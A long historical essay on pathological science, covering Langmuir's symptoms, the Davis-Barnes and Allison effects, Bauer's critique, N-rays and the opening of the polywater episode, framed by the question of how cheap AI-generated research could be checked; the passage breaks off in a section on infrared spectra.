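# Lessons from N-rays, polywater and cold fusion for AI-generated research

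## What pathological science is, and why cheap research raises the question again

Pathological science is honest research on an effect that does not exist. The American chemist Irving Langmuir introduced the term in a talk at a General Electric laboratory in December 1953. He meant cases in which competent scientists fooled themselves and then, for a while, much of their field. Hundreds of papers might appear over fifteen or twenty years before interest died away. The best-known examples are N-rays, a form of radiation that a French physicist announced in 1903; polywater, a supposed new form of water that chemists studied in the 1960s; and cold fusion, the 1989 claim of a nuclear reaction in a table-top cell.

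Each time, somebody had to find the mistake. Usually this took a handful of people who spent days or months on it, had access to the laboratory or the samples, and knew the subject well enough to see what had gone wrong. They could keep up because surprising claims came a few at a time. Since about 2022, software has been able to write papers that look sound at almost no cost, but the number of people who can go into a laboratory and check them has not grown comparably. Whether the old corrections can still work when claims cost almost nothing to produce depends on how much time, access and expertise they required, which is largely a historical question.

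### What the term covers

Langmuir never published the talk. Robert Hall of General Electric transcribed it from a poor disk recording, and the company distributed the text fifteen years after he gave it. In *Pathological Science*, Langmuir (1968) describes cases with "no dishonesty involved", in which people are led astray by wishful thinking, subjective effects and what he called threshold interactions, which are judgements at the limit of what the eye or an instrument can detect.

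Pathological science differs from fraud, where somebody knows the result is false. Denis Rousseau, a physical chemist who helped expose polywater, thought fraud was much rarer. In *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, Rousseau (1992) attributed most errors in science to self-delusion and the sloppiness that comes with it. Pathological science also differs from pseudoscience, though the two overlap. Elton and Spencer (2020), in *Pathological Water Science*, point out that most people who get caught up in pathological science are trained researchers who use the scientific method well but are misled anyway. They reserve the term for unreal phenomena that absorb "extended time and resources", so a physicist who misreads a meter and corrects the paper a month later has made an ordinary error.

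Weak statistics are harder to distinguish from pathological science. A study has low statistical power when it has too few observations to detect a real effect reliably. Results from small studies vary widely around the truth, and if people report only the exciting ones, the literature can fill with chance results even if nobody strains to see a faint glow. Langmuir described how his nephew David and some friends tried the card-guessing experiments of J. B. Rhine, who believed he had demonstrated extrasensory perception at Duke University. Luck alone should give an average of 5 correct guesses in 25. The friends scored well above 5 over many evenings and nearly wrote to Rhine about it, but they kept going and the average sank back to 5. Nothing about this was pathological. If each guess has a one-in-five chance of being right, a run of 25 cards gives 7 or more correct guesses about 22% of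 the time. Luck can't explain Rhine's own average of about 7 over an enormous number of trials, and Langmuir suspected selection. According to Langmuir, Rhine kept a filing cabinet of low-scoring results that he had left out of his book because he believed the guessers had missed on purpose to spite him.

### The Davis-Barnes effect

Langmuir's interest in the subject began in April 1929, when Bergen Davis, a physicist at Columbia University, came to General Electric to describe experiments he had done with Arthur Barnes. A polonium source sent alpha particles, which are helium nuclei with two positive charges, down a vacuum tube alongside a stream of electrons. At about 590 volts the electrons moved at the same speed as the alpha particles, and Davis and Barnes thought an alpha particle might then pick one up. That would halve its charge, so a magnet would bend its path only half as much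 and it would miss the zinc sulphide screen, which gave off a tiny flash when an alpha particle hit it. Barnes counted the flashes by eye, through a microscope, in a dark room.

Davis reported that alpha particles captured electrons at 590 volts, and also at ten or twelve other voltages that matched the electron speeds in Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. At each peak about 80% of the alpha particles picked up an electron, and changing the voltage by a hundredth of a volt reduced the capture to nothing. Oddly, the strength of the electron current made no difference, and the effect survived even when the filament that supplied the electrons had cooled to room temperature. Davis explained that electrons are waves and so need not actually be there. But the experiments looked careful and were described in detail. Arnold Sommerfeld in Germany had developed a theory of how the capture might happen,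 and Willis Whitney, who ran the General Electric laboratory, proposed giving Davis perhaps several thousand dollars' worth of Geiger-counter equipment.

Langmuir wanted to look first. Two days later he and a colleague, C. W. Hewlett, went to New York, sat in the dark for half an hour to adapt their eyes, and counted flashes. Langmuir got 50 or 60 and Hewlett 70. Barnes got 230, and then about 200. Langmuir does not give the length of each count, but he put the rate at about one flash a second, so even two minutes should have produced only about 120. Barnes also had a rule for ignoring the bright flashes, which he blamed on contamination but Langmuir thought were the real ones.

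An assistant named Hull then set the voltage on a meter whose scale ran to a thousand volts, and read it to a hundredth of a volt. Barnes counted 52 at 325.01 volts, 48 at 325.02, and 107 at 325.015, which he took to be a peak. Langmuir whispered to Hull to change the voltage by a tenth of a volt, ten times the supposed width of the peak. Barnes, who didn't know about the change, counted 96.

Langmuir then tried a blind test, in which the person measuring does not know which condition is present. He wrote sequences of voltage-on and voltage-off on a card for Hull to follow, and Barnes's counts matched them. But the test was not really blind, because Barnes could see Hull sit back in his chair when the voltage was off and he had nothing to adjust. Langmuir then had Hull switch between 325 and 320 volts instead, and adjust the dial just as carefully at both. From then on the readings bore no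 relation to the voltage, and only about half of the twelve were right.

Barnes said at once that the tube was gassy and that heat must have bent the plates. Davis could not believe it and went ahead with his paper at the National Academy of Sciences. Langmuir wrote him a 22-page letter with all the data and sent a copy to Bohr, asking him to pass it on in confidence to people who might be about to repeat the experiment. By Langmuir's account, this prevented many experiments. One man in England who hadn't heard of the letter tried and could not confirm the effect. Barnes still published a paper in 1930. The next year he and Davis reported that they could not reproduce their results and acknowledged that suggestion might have influenced the counts. Langmuir gave this account 24 years later and it reflects well on him, but the retraction supports its main point.

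Davis brought General Electric persuasive research, meaning work that looks sound to a competent reader whether or not anyone has tested its central claim. It looked sound to Whitney and Sommerfeld, who were competent readers. Davis did not have a validated result, which is a claim that has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. Barnes did run blanks, with the voltage on and off, and they satisfied him, but he knew which was which, so they would have satisfied him even if the claim were false.

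### Six symptoms, then three

Langmuir compared the Davis-Barnes effect with N-rays and with mitogenetic rays, a faint ultraviolet radiation that some biologists of the 1920s thought growing onion roots sent to one another. He drew up a list of what they had in common, and called the items symptoms:

1. The maximum effect comes from "a causative agent of barely detectable intensity", and its size is "substantially independent of the intensity of the cause".
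2. The effect "remains close to the limit of detectability", or it takes many measurements because the results have very low statistical significance.
3. "Claims of great accuracy."
4. "Fantastic theories contrary to experience."
5. Proponents meet criticism with ad hoc excuses "thought up on the spur of the moment".
6. Supporters gain on critics until the ratio between them is "somewhere near 50%", after which it "falls gradually to oblivion".

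The most important of these symptoms is the faintness of the effect. If one onion root bends another with ultraviolet light, ten roots should bend it more and a lamp more still, but neither happened with mitogenetic rays. Langmuir argued that only a faint signal leaves room for belief. A faint signal also lets people choose which readings to keep. Near the threshold of detection there is always some reason to throw out a reading, and people throw out the ones that don't fit without noticing. The rise and fall in the number of supporters is less a symptom than a description of how the episode unfolds, and nobody can identify it until the episode is nearly over.

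Rousseau reduced the six to two and added a third. The effect sits at the limit of detectability, with no steady relation between its size and its cause; the investigators readily disregard established theory; and they avoid critical experiments, whose outcome would differ clearly depending on whether the effect is real. Rousseau thought this avoidance the most important trait. The investigators add a significant figure or explore some variant, but never make the measurement that could show the effect isn't real. If an outsider makes it, they find a fault in it. Davis and Barnes fit the description closely. They hoped to use their peaks to refine the value of the Rydberg constant, a basic number in spectroscopy that physicists already knew to about one part in a hundred million, but it was a visitor who thought of hiding the voltage from the man doing the counting.

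### The Allison effect

The work of Fred Allison, a physicist in Alabama, is a harder case for the list. A magnetic field rotates the plane of polarisation of light passing through a liquid. From 1927 Allison reported that the rotation lagged slightly behind the field, that he could distinguish lags that differed by about three ten-billionths of a second, and that each dissolved compound had its own lag. He measured the lag by sliding a contact along a pair of wires until the light of a spark, seen through the liquid, looked dimmest.

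Allison's work had nearly every symptom of pathological science. The effect disappeared below a concentration of about 10⁻⁸ molar, which is extremely dilute, and above it adding more of the substance made no difference. Sodium nitrate and sodium chloride gave different readings, although at such dilutions both salts have separated into ions and the sodium should behave the same in each. Allison counted sixteen isotopes of lead and announced new elements, alabamine and virginium, and hundreds of papers appeared. At Berkeley the chemist G. N. Lewis bet his colleague Wendell Latimer ten dollars that the effect was not real. Latimer spent three weeks with Allison, set up the apparatus, got results good enough to win the bet, and in 1933 published a detection of hydrogen of mass three, now called tritium. Years later he told Langmuir that he had never been able to repeat it. Tritium does exist,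 so the worthless method had led to a true conclusion.

Langmuir said that the American Chemical Society had decided to take no more papers on the effect but made one exception because of a blind test. Faculty members, he said, had made up twenty or thirty solutions, labelled them secretly and given them to Allison, who identified every one. Hall, in his notes to the talk, thought Langmuir might have meant a 1932 paper by J. L. McGhee and M. Lawrenz, in which Allison correctly identified all twelve numbered unknowns in three hours. Guessing would not produce results like these. Langmuir had no explanation. "You'd think that would be the beginning, not the end," he said, but the effect came to nothing.

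The obvious guess is that information leaked, as it did from Hull's chair, but neither Langmuir nor Hall could identify a leak. Passing one blind test is weaker evidence than it sounds. The result needed independent replication, meaning a repetition by people whose materials, methods and assumptions do not share the original's possible flaws. Latimer's success hardly counts, because he had learned the method from Allison, along with whatever was wrong with it. Allison never gave up on the effect. Hall wrote in 1968 that Allison had retired and still spent his summers working on it with students at Auburn University.

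### Bauer's objection

If an effect can pass a blind test and still end up on the list because it faded away, the label seems to be a judgement made afterwards by the side that won. Henry Bauer, a chemist who spent much of his career in electrochemistry, has argued this. In a 2002 essay, quoted extensively by the advocacy site Cold Fusion Now, he wrote that "many praised pieces of research satisfy one or more of Langmuir's criteria". His examples include semiconductors, which behaved erratically in the 1930s because of impurities that nobody could then detect, and lasers, which some eminent people went on calling impossible after others had built them. In *Anomalistics, Pseudo-Science, Junk Science, Denialism*, Bauer (2014) adds meteorites, which scientists once dismissed, and argues that such labels only reflect what established science accepts at the time.

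Even people who like the term concede some of this. Turro writes in *Toward a general theory of pathological science* that the further a claim departs from accepted theory, the greater the odds of a revolution and the odds of a delusion. The carbon molecule C60 and high-temperature superconductors both looked completely implausible at first.

Hall, who preserved Langmuir's list of pathological cases, may have misapplied the label himself. *Physics Today* printed the talk in 1989, and in his epilogue to that version, Langmuir and Hall (1989), *Pathological Science*, he added "the photomechanical and electromechanical effects" to the pathological cases. Faust, Michel and colleagues (1990) replied, in *'Pathological Science'*, that he had not said which effects or materials he meant, and that on a broad reading he might be denying piezoelectricity, the long-established link between pressure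 and voltage in some crystals. A later review, *Athermal photoelectronic effects in non-crystalline chalcogenides* (2020), treats the photomechanical effect, in which light hardens the surface of certain semiconductors, as real. Researchers have studied it since 1957 in germanium, silicon and indium antimonide. In *Direct evidence and atomic-scale mechanisms of reduced dislocation mobility* (2025), experimenters pressed a fine tip into a crystal of another material, zinc sulphide, in darkness and under light. The crystal was harder under light, and the defects beneath the dent had spread less far. None of this settles whether the particular claims Hall had in mind were right, but his possible mistake is a reason to doubt how reliable the label is.

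Quasicrystals are a good test of Bauer's point. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern in an aluminium-manganese alloy with a symmetry that crystallographers then thought impossible. The eminent chemist Linus Pauling rejected the idea of quasicrystals until his death, but Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011. A critic using Langmuir's list could have faulted Shechtman for a theory contrary to experience, but for little else. The diffraction spots were sharp, other laboratories made the alloys and saw the spots too, and within a few years they had grown quasicrystals large enough to study with X-rays.

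Langmuir answered his audience in much the same way. One listener suggested that an astronomical event that happens once in a million years would fit the same criteria. Langmuir said he did not want to rely on any one symptom, and that time was the real check. Another objected that the list would fit the theory of relativity, whose supporters had measured tiny shifts of starlight near the edge of the sun. Langmuir replied that when X-rays were first reported to be waves, readers had to keep an open mind, because the claim might have been wishful thinking. Within three or four years, physicists were measuring the wavelengths precisely. Pathological effects mostly "hang fire" for years without getting any clearer.

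The symptoms are therefore warnings about where to check closely, and a claim can show several of them and still be right. A 1990 letter in Physics Today made this point about one symptom, arguing that a claim of great accuracy is not a flaw unless someone shows that it is unjustified. Bauer also took the label as a charge of misconduct. Carroll, who compiled *The Skeptic's Dictionary*, replied that misconduct is intentional and that the phrase had never implied it. Bauer is right that the list alone can't settle whether a claim is wrong. His wish to drop the term altogether is less convincing, because an afternoon's test was enough to settle whether Barnes's counts followed the voltage.

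### Cheap claims and four questions

Hall guessed in 1968 that pathological science would grow at least as fast as scientific activity. By 2020 Elton and Spencer were complaining of "a deluge of low-quality papers", which they blamed on the pressure to publish, weak journals and preprint servers. Language models can add to that deluge. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and further training turns it into an assistant that can answer questions and write prose and computer code. An AI research agent runs such a model in a loop with other software. The model proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it or sends instructions to laboratory equipment, uses the results to choose the next step, and in the end writes the paper, all with little human help. An agent can run a proper test and produce a validated result, but it can also produce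 a persuasive paper without doing so. Because fluent, well-organised prose now takes almost no effort to produce, readers can no longer take it as a sign that somebody spent months on the work.

The defence against such papers is a correction mechanism, meaning any test, event or standing practice that makes a research community drop a false result. Four questions show what each mechanism depends on, and we can try them out on Langmuir's trip to Columbia.

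The trip took two experienced researchers a day in the laboratory, plus the time to write 22 pages. That is little work for one claim, but doing the same for ten thousand is not feasible.

General Electric paid for the check on Davis and Barnes more or less by accident, because Whitney was about to spend money and Langmuir was curious. Columbia paid nothing to have its error found. Nobody had the job of checking the work, and if Davis had given his talk somewhere else, perhaps nobody would have gone to check.

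Barnes could have kept the visitors out but was glad to see them, and then he rejected their verdict. Proponents can reject a result because of what the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenter's regress, which Labinger and Weininger (2005) describe in *Controversy in Chemistry*. Scientists normally judge whether someone has done an experiment competently by whether it comes out right, but when they dispute whether an effect exists, they don't agree on what the right result would be. A believer can therefore always call a failed replication incompetent. Langmuir avoided most of this problem by using Barnes's own tube, assistant and eyes, which left only the gas in the tube to blame.

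If AI reduces the work of testing claims as much as the work of making them, the balance between the two may hold. In this case, it would have helped with some of the correction. Software could have shuffled the voltages and logged the counts, with no assistant in view to give the answer away, and a language model could have drafted the letter to Davis in a minute. But somebody would still have had to go into the dark room at Columbia and notice what Hull was doing with his chair.

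## N-rays, 1903 to 1906

René Blondlot, a professor of physics at the university in Nancy, in eastern France, announced a new radiation in 1903 and named it N-rays after the city. Other French scientists soon reported N-rays from plants, muscles and the human brain, while physicists in Germany and Britain mostly saw nothing. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's dark laboratory twenty-five years before Langmuir made a similar visit to Columbia. Wood stayed for about three hours, secretly interfered with the apparatus, and published a letter describing what happened. The letter is the best-known part of the affair, but support for the rays had begun to fall before he wrote it, and it did not refute Blondlot's best evidence, which was photographic.

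### Why another ray was easy to believe

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays at the end of 1895, and a few months later Henri Becquerel found that uranium also gave off penetrating radiation. No theory had predicted either. More than a thousand papers on X-rays appeared in 1896, and people announced rays from glow-worms, chalk and candle flames, most of which were soon forgotten. Martins points out in *Os "Raios N" de René Blondlot*, a detailed history of the affair, that one more ray therefore contradicted nothing physicists knew.

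Blondlot was also a credible discoverer. He had measured the speed of radio waves at 298,000 kilometres a second and had won two prizes from the French Academy of Sciences. In a 1980 study, the historian Mary Jo Nye added social reasons for the enthusiasm: national pride, Nancy's rivalry with Paris, ambition, and some supporters' hope that the rays would confirm their spiritualist beliefs. Martins objects that Marie and Pierre Curie worked under much the same pressures without making a similar error. Nye's reasons may explain why Blondlot's colleagues joined in so quickly, but they don't identify the mistake in the experiments.

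### The spark and the prism

In 1903 physicists still did not know whether X-rays were waves. If they were, they might be polarised, that is, vibrate in one particular direction across the beam. Blondlot tested for this with an electric spark. The coil that drove his X-ray tube also charged a second pair of wires, whose sharpened ends almost touched, so each pulse of X-rays came with a tiny spark in the gap. Blondlot thought the rays made the spark brighter. He turned the gap to different angles and judged the brightness by eye. In *"N" Rays*, a translation of his papers, Blondlot (1905) reported that the spark was brightest when it lay parallel to the stream of electrons in the tube, and that the rays had no effect on it when it lay at right angles to the stream. He also reported that the effect appeared only when the spark was "very small and faint".

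A plate of quartz or a lump of sugar in the beam seemed to turn the angle of greatest brightness, as either would with polarised light. Mica had an effect too, and Blondlot inferred that it was bending the rays. But Röntgen and others had tried to bend X-rays with prisms and failed, so Blondlot tried it himself. He made a narrow beam with slits in two sheets of lead, set the spark to one side, out of the beam's path, and put a quartz prism in the beam. The spark brightened, and it faded when he took the prism out. Nothing happened if he set the prism at a different angle or used a flat plate of quartz.

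He reasoned that X-rays do not bend but whatever brightened the spark did, so the spark had been responding to something else all along. In March 1903 he announced "a new species of light", though he could have doubted the spark instead. His argument is valid if the observations are right, and he had run sensible controls. But he always knew which piece of quartz was in the beam, just as Barnes knew when the voltage was on, so the controls had the same weakness as the original observation.

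By that summer Blondlot had reported N-rays from gas lamps and the sun. He was also detecting them with phosphorescent calcium sulphide, whose glow they seemed to strengthen. In December Augustin Charpentier, a professor of medical physics at Nancy, reported them from nerves and muscles. The next year Jean Becquerel, Henri's son, reported that chloroform stopped sand from giving them off.

Blondlot's measurements were harder to dismiss than the claims about chloroform. In January 1904 he reported how strongly aluminium bent eight kinds of N-ray. For one of them, a prism gave a refractive index of 1.68, and a lens at three different distances gave 1.67, 1.66 and 1.67. John Burke, at Cambridge, had seen no N-rays but thought Blondlot's wavelength measurements left little doubt that the effect was real. The Canadian physicist C. Schenck then checked the geometry. Blondlot's slit was 5 millimetres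 wide and 14 centimetres from the lamp, so the beam would have spread over about 2 degrees, yet two of the rays he had separated were only 1.5 degrees apart. Even if the rays existed, he could not have measured them that way. A lens might have narrowed the beam, but Blondlot had not mentioned one and, according to Martins, never replied to Schenck. His numbers may have agreed because he knew roughly where to expect the next bright line.

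### Photographing the spark

N-rays had no direct effect on a photographic plate, but a plate could record the spark. In the method Blondlot published in February 1904, the spark sat in a cardboard box behind ground glass and lit half of a plate at a time. While the first half faced the spark, a lead screen wrapped in wet paper kept the rays out. Blondlot then slid the frame across, which brought the second half into place and moved the screen aside. He did this every five seconds to the beat of a metronome, for about a hundred seconds. All but one of about forty such trials gave a stronger image on the side with the rays.

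The photographs looked objective because suggestion cannot affect a photographic plate, and comparing two halves of one plate ruled out differences in the emulsion or developing. The mathematician Henri Poincaré visited Nancy and saw no change in the glowing screens, but he found the photographs conclusive.

Somebody still moved the frame by hand and knew which half was which. In a hundred-second trial, an extra quarter of a second at each stop on one side would give that side 5 per cent more exposure. Blondlot also had to adjust the spark beforehand, by trial and error, until he could see it respond to N-rays. When one plate showed no difference, he concluded that the spark had not been sensitive. This is what Collins called the experimenter's regress, since the only sign that the detector worked was that it detected the rays.

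### How many people saw them

*Comptes rendus*, the Academy's weekly journal, published four papers on N-rays in the first half of 1903, all by Blondlot. It published 54 in the first half of 1904 (53 by Martins's count) and none in 1905.

Estimates of how many people confirmed the rays run from about 20 to more than 100. The low figure comes from the chemist Irving Klotz, who wrote a popular account of the affair in 1980. It may be a count of authors in *Comptes rendus*, since Martins's list for the first half of 1904 has 19 names. The high figure, about 120 scientists and 300 articles, usually comes from a 1977 paper by the physicist Robert Lagemann and may include people who wrote about the rays without seeing them.

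Sources also differ on the number of papers. The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907) gives 176 original papers between 1903 and 1906. George Stradling, who reviewed the literature in 1907, counted the research papers for and against N-rays month by month. His counts, which Martins reprints, add up to 171 for both sides, so the 176 probably include papers by critics.

| Period | For N-rays | Against |
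|---|---|---|
| January to June 1903 | 7 | 0 |
| July to December 1903 | 8 | 3 |
| January to June 1904 | 78 | 24 |
| July to December 1904 | 22 | 7 |
| 1905 | 5 | 15 |
| January 1906 | 2 | 0 |

### Why the failures abroad did not settle it

As early as September 1903, four German physicists, including the infrared specialist Heinrich Rubens, told a meeting in Berlin that they had tried Blondlot's experiments and seen nothing. In Britain, Lord Kelvin and William Crookes also failed to reproduce them. But a null result can always mean that the experiment was badly done, and the Germans partly conceded this. One of them said that the switch on his coil might have been too irregular. Rubens, who had written to Blondlot and received a helpful reply, said only that the experiments were very difficult and that he had no result so far.

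Blondlot had other ways to explain a failure. He wrote in November 1903 that some people saw the brightening at once and others needed practice. At the end of February 1904 he announced a second kind of ray, N₁, that made a spark fainter, so a change in either direction could now count as a detection. Soon afterwards he added that N-rays made a glowing screen look brighter only from directly in front, and dimmer from a steep angle, so there was no point in showing the experiment to an audience. According to The Spectator, some of his defenders suggested that only the more sensitive brains of the Latin races could perceive the rays, because fog had dulled the British and beer had dulled the Germans.

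Otto Lummer, in Berlin, explained how the illusion might arise. In the dark, the outer retina is more sensitive to faint light than the centre, so a small eye movement can make a dim patch seem to brighten. This accounted well for the brightening seen on the screens, but not for the photographs.

The most thorough critic was Enrico Salvioni, a physicist at Messina who began as a believer and worked on the rays for months. He moved a thin glowing line along the beam, looking for the points where it brightened. The more carefully he looked, the more points he found, eventually 50 or 60 in less than 20 centimetres. In July 1904 he reported that he still saw them when he turned off the lamp or took away the lens. This was strong evidence against the method, but because it came from his own eyes and apparatus, Blondlot's supporters could say that he had never learned to see N-rays.

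Even so, the criticism seems to have had an effect. By Stradling's count, papers in favour fell from 17 in June to 10 in July and 1 in August. The summer break explains some of the drop, but Martins calculates that it normally cut the Academy's output by only about 40 per cent. He thinks Salvioni's work, the studies of vision and the stranger claims about nerves and anaesthetics together frightened people off.

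### Wood's three hours in Nancy

Rubens urged Wood, an expert in optics at Johns Hopkins University, to visit Blondlot's laboratory. Wood went in September 1904 and wrote to the journal *Nature* on the 22nd, without naming Blondlot or the city. The website Kook Science reproduces the letter in full.

Wood's hosts first showed him the spark, which an aluminium lens was supposed to brighten by concentrating the rays on it. He saw no change, and they told him his eyes were not sensitive enough. He then offered to put his hand in the beam at moments he chose while they watched the screen and called out when it dimmed. They were never right, and when he held his hand still in the beam, they reported that the screen alternately brightened and darkened.

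Next they made a photograph in front of Wood. He estimated that the spark's brightness fluctuated by 25 per cent, and he noticed that the person shifting the plate every five seconds knew which side was receiving the rays. The second objection is stronger. Unconsciously holding the plate a little longer on one side could produce 39 successes in 40, whereas random flicker could not, because it would favour each side about equally often.

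The third experiment used an aluminium prism, which supposedly spread the rays from a slit about 3 millimetres wide into a spectrum. The observers located the rays by moving a thin phosphorescent line across the spectrum, and they said they could detect a shift of less than a tenth of a millimetre. Wood asked how so wide a beam could show such fine detail, and they told him that this was one of the astounding properties of the rays. At some point he removed the prism in the dark, and the observers still reported the bright and dark places in the same positions.

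Wood also asked the experimenters to tell from the screen whether he had placed the prism with its edge to the left or right. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. Someone guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight, so the result proves little about their eyesight. But someone who could see the spectrum well enough to answer correctly nine times out of ten would get all three wrong only one time in a thousand.

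The last demonstration used a large steel file, because Blondlot believed that hardened steel gave off N-rays. Spots of luminous paint were supposed to look sharper as the file came closer. Wood held the file behind his back and moved his arm, and his host described the usual changes. They then tried a clock face in a dimly lit room. His host could make out the hands when Wood held the file near the host's eyes, and just as well when Wood secretly used a piece of wood of the same size and shape.

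Removing the prism was the most damaging of these tests. Blondlot had already reported that the effects of N-rays started late and lingered, which could explain the mistakes about the hand. He had also reported that some materials stored the rays, which might explain the result with the file. Neither property could spread a beam into a spectrum without a prism.

In general, the tester secretly removes the supposed cause, leaves everything else the observer could notice unchanged, and checks whether the reading changes. If it doesn't, the supposed cause was not producing the reading, and the tester doesn't need to know what was. Researchers now try this method on neural networks. Salvioni had removed the supposed cause two months before Wood did, but he knew that he had removed it. Wood's test required permission to enter the laboratory, observers whom Blondlot accepted as able to see the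 rays, and darkness.

Wood ended by proposing a test of the photographs. Someone would make two identical screens from thin aluminium sheets, one with wet paper sealed inside and the other with dry paper. Water was supposed to stop N-rays, so only the dry screen would let them through. One person would choose the screen for each exposure and keep a record, sometimes using the same screen two or three times in a row. A second person would expose a dozen or more plates without knowing which screen was in place. Wood thought a day would be enough. The test would be double-blind if the person judging the plates also didn't know which screen had been used, but Wood did not specify this. If the screens were used in random order, a person guessing would identify the screen correctly for all of twelve plates only about once in four thousand attempts.

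### Better photographs and sealed boxes

Blondlot addressed the objection about timing but did not adopt the blind test. In November 1904 he reported twelve new trials in which a rotating drum recorded every movement of the plate. The two exposures never differed by more than half a second in fifty. He then gave the side without rays about a second of extra exposure, but the side with rays still came out stronger.

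In 1905 Blondlot added a telephone receiver to the circuit so that an assistant could hear whether the spark was steady. Of 35 trials, 23 showed a striking difference, 8 a noticeable one and 4 a weaker one, all in the expected direction. Scientific American's *Photographic Records of the Action of N-Rays* (1905) judged the experiments "free from any objection". They were much better than the first series, and unconscious timing can no longer explain the results. But the same report mentions that Blondlot's team rejected photographs when they noticed an irregularity in the spark, and the team knew which side was which. The sparks were also so faint that a small change in brightness made a large difference on the plate, whether N-rays or a stray electrical influence caused it. Blondlot had tried to exclude such influences by using metal screens and by replacing fresh water with salt water,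 which let the rays through. Burke, who had repeated the original version of the experiment, always got two equal images.

In France the argument had moved into the *Revue scientifique*, which Henri Piéron, a 23-year-old psychologist, helped to edit. The journal printed Wood's letter in French in October 1904 and spent the next two months publishing scientists' opinions on the rays. Éleuthère Mascart, the head of the Academy, had helped to make one of the photographs in Nancy, but now said he had no opinion. Younger physicists such as Paul Langevin and Jean Perrin said openly that they did not believe in the rays. Piéron later called this a contagion of doubt. The Academy still gave Blondlot a prize of 50,000 francs that December, five times his yearly salary, although Poincaré rewrote the citation so that it rested mainly on Blondlot's earlier work.

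Mascart returned to the prism experiment and published the results in January 1906. He, Blondlot and two others each moved a glowing line along a scale and noted where it brightened. In Martins's account, nobody tried removing the prism. Their readings agreed only to within about 2.5 millimetres, although they had told Wood they could detect a tenth of a millimetre, and two of them missed a brightening that the others saw.

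The *Revue scientifique* also proposed a simple test, which historians usually date to 1906. Someone would seal hardened steel in some boxes and lead in other, identical boxes, and Blondlot or his assistants would say which held the steel. By his own account, hardened steel gave off N-rays indefinitely, so the test needed no lamp or coil. Blondlot refused, saying that the phenomena were "far too delicate for such a trial", and left everyone to form their own opinion. Two years earlier he had written to a British journal that, of a large number of visitors, only three or four had been unable to see the effects.

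### How much rests on Wood's word

In 1993 the sociologist Malcolm Ashmore criticised the standard story for relying on Wood's own account of the visit. Martins has similar doubts. No second witness confirms Wood's account. Wood admitted that he arrived sceptical, and he could have exaggerated or left out demonstrations that worked.

Later writers have also embellished the story. Wood did not write in the letter who was taking the readings when he removed the prism. *September 1904*, an account from the American Physical Society (APS), names Blondlot, while Tes' *Historic Blunders* names his assistant. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *n rays* (2013), Langmuir described Wood slipping the prism into his pocket, which is not in the letter either. By Stradling's count, the number of supporting papers began to fall two months before the letter appeared, although the magazine Skeptic calls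 the letter the beginning of the end.

Wood's testimony is the only direct evidence that the observers in Nancy saw N-rays when the supposed cause was absent, but the case against the rays holds without it. Salvioni had found the same false sightings in his own laboratory, Schenck's objection relied only on dimensions Blondlot had published, and several physicists had independently failed to detect the rays. Blondlot also turned down a test that should have been easy to pass if he was right. By contrast, people all over the world were repeating Röntgen's experiments within weeks of his announcement.

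The later photographs remain unexplained. Stradling and Lagemann both suggested that Blondlot's assistant might have faked results, but Martins replies that the assistant could not have faked the later plates or the observations made in other cities. Martins considers fraud the only possible explanation of the photographs, but biased selection could also explain them, because people who knew which side should be brighter were still deciding which plates to reject. Wood's day with the wet and dry screens could have ruled out this bias. Blondlot worked on N-rays for many more years and deposited several sealed papers at the Academy, which, according to Martins, nobody has studied.

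## Polywater, 1962 to 1974

Polywater was harder to dismiss than N-rays because anyone with a microscope could see the liquid. Laboratories in several countries collected this strange liquid from fine glass capillaries, and the dispute was over what it was made of. Supporters thought it was a new form of water whose molecules had linked into large networks. It turned out to be ordinary water with impurities, but chemists took about ten years to agree on that, largely because nobody had enough of it to analyse properly.

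### Hair-thin tubes

Nikolai Fedyakin studied water in very narrow tubes at a technological institute in Kostroma, north-east of Moscow. According to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), he condensed water vapour in a tube as wide as a human hair, sealed it, and found a few weeks later that the liquid had separated into two parts, one denser than ordinary water. He published the result in 1962. Boris Derjaguin, an eminent physical chemist in Moscow, joined him and gradually took over the work.

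Derjaguin's group drew fresh capillaries from glass or quartz and left them above water, in air slightly too dry for ordinary water to condense. Within a few days some of the tubes contained liquid. The ordinary water in it then evaporated and left a thick residue, which Rousseau compares to petroleum jelly. He gives its reported freezing point as −50 °C and boiling point as about 300 °C. Distillations puts the boiling point near 200 °C, and Time's *Unnatural Water*, from December 1969, put it at about 540 °C. Reporters may have caused some of these differences, but a pure substance has a single boiling point at a given pressure, whereas a salt solution's boiling point rises as the solution gets more concentrated.

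Derjaguin had also obtained odd liquids from acetone, methanol and acetic acid. The supposed networks in polywater depended on hydrogen bonds, in which a hydrogen atom attached to one oxygen atom is attracted to a second oxygen atom. Manning, Adams and colleagues (1972), in *Polywater*, a review and set of experiments for the Canadian government, point out that acetone cannot form such a network. Something from the glass, or a reaction on its surface, was a likelier explanation for the liquid from acetone, and could have explained polywater too.

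In the Canadian experiments, at most 15 per cent of the capillaries in a batch contained any liquid, and most laboratories had only micrograms to work with. A few micrograms were enough to watch a column freeze under a microscope or measure how the liquid bent light, but too little for a normal chemical analysis. If dissolved glass made up a thousandth of a one-microgram sample, a chemist had to detect a billionth of a gram of it. As late as October 1970, Time's *Doubts about Polywater* estimated that the world's supply would hardly fill a vodka glass.

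Few people outside the Soviet Union noticed the work until Derjaguin spoke in Nottingham in 1966. Even there, only Brian Pethica, director of a Unilever laboratory in England, took much interest. His group made similar columns of liquid and published a paper in *Nature* in 1969. The group confirmed some of the physical properties, but according to Manning and colleagues, its spectra were all consistent with ordinary water. The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?* reports Pethica's warning that nobody could rule out an impure solution until more of the liquid was available.

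### The 1969 spectrum

The atoms in a molecule vibrate like weights joined by springs, and they absorb infrared light that matches the frequency of the vibration. For two atoms with masses m₁ and m₂, joined by a bond of stiffness k, the frequency is

f = (1/2π) √(k/μ), where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂).

An infrared spectrum shows how much light a sample absorbs at each infrared frequency, and chemists can use it to work out which kinds of bond the sample contains. Ordinary water absorbs strongly near 3,400 cm⁻¹ (waves per centimetre) because its oxygen-hydrogen bonds stretch at about that frequency.

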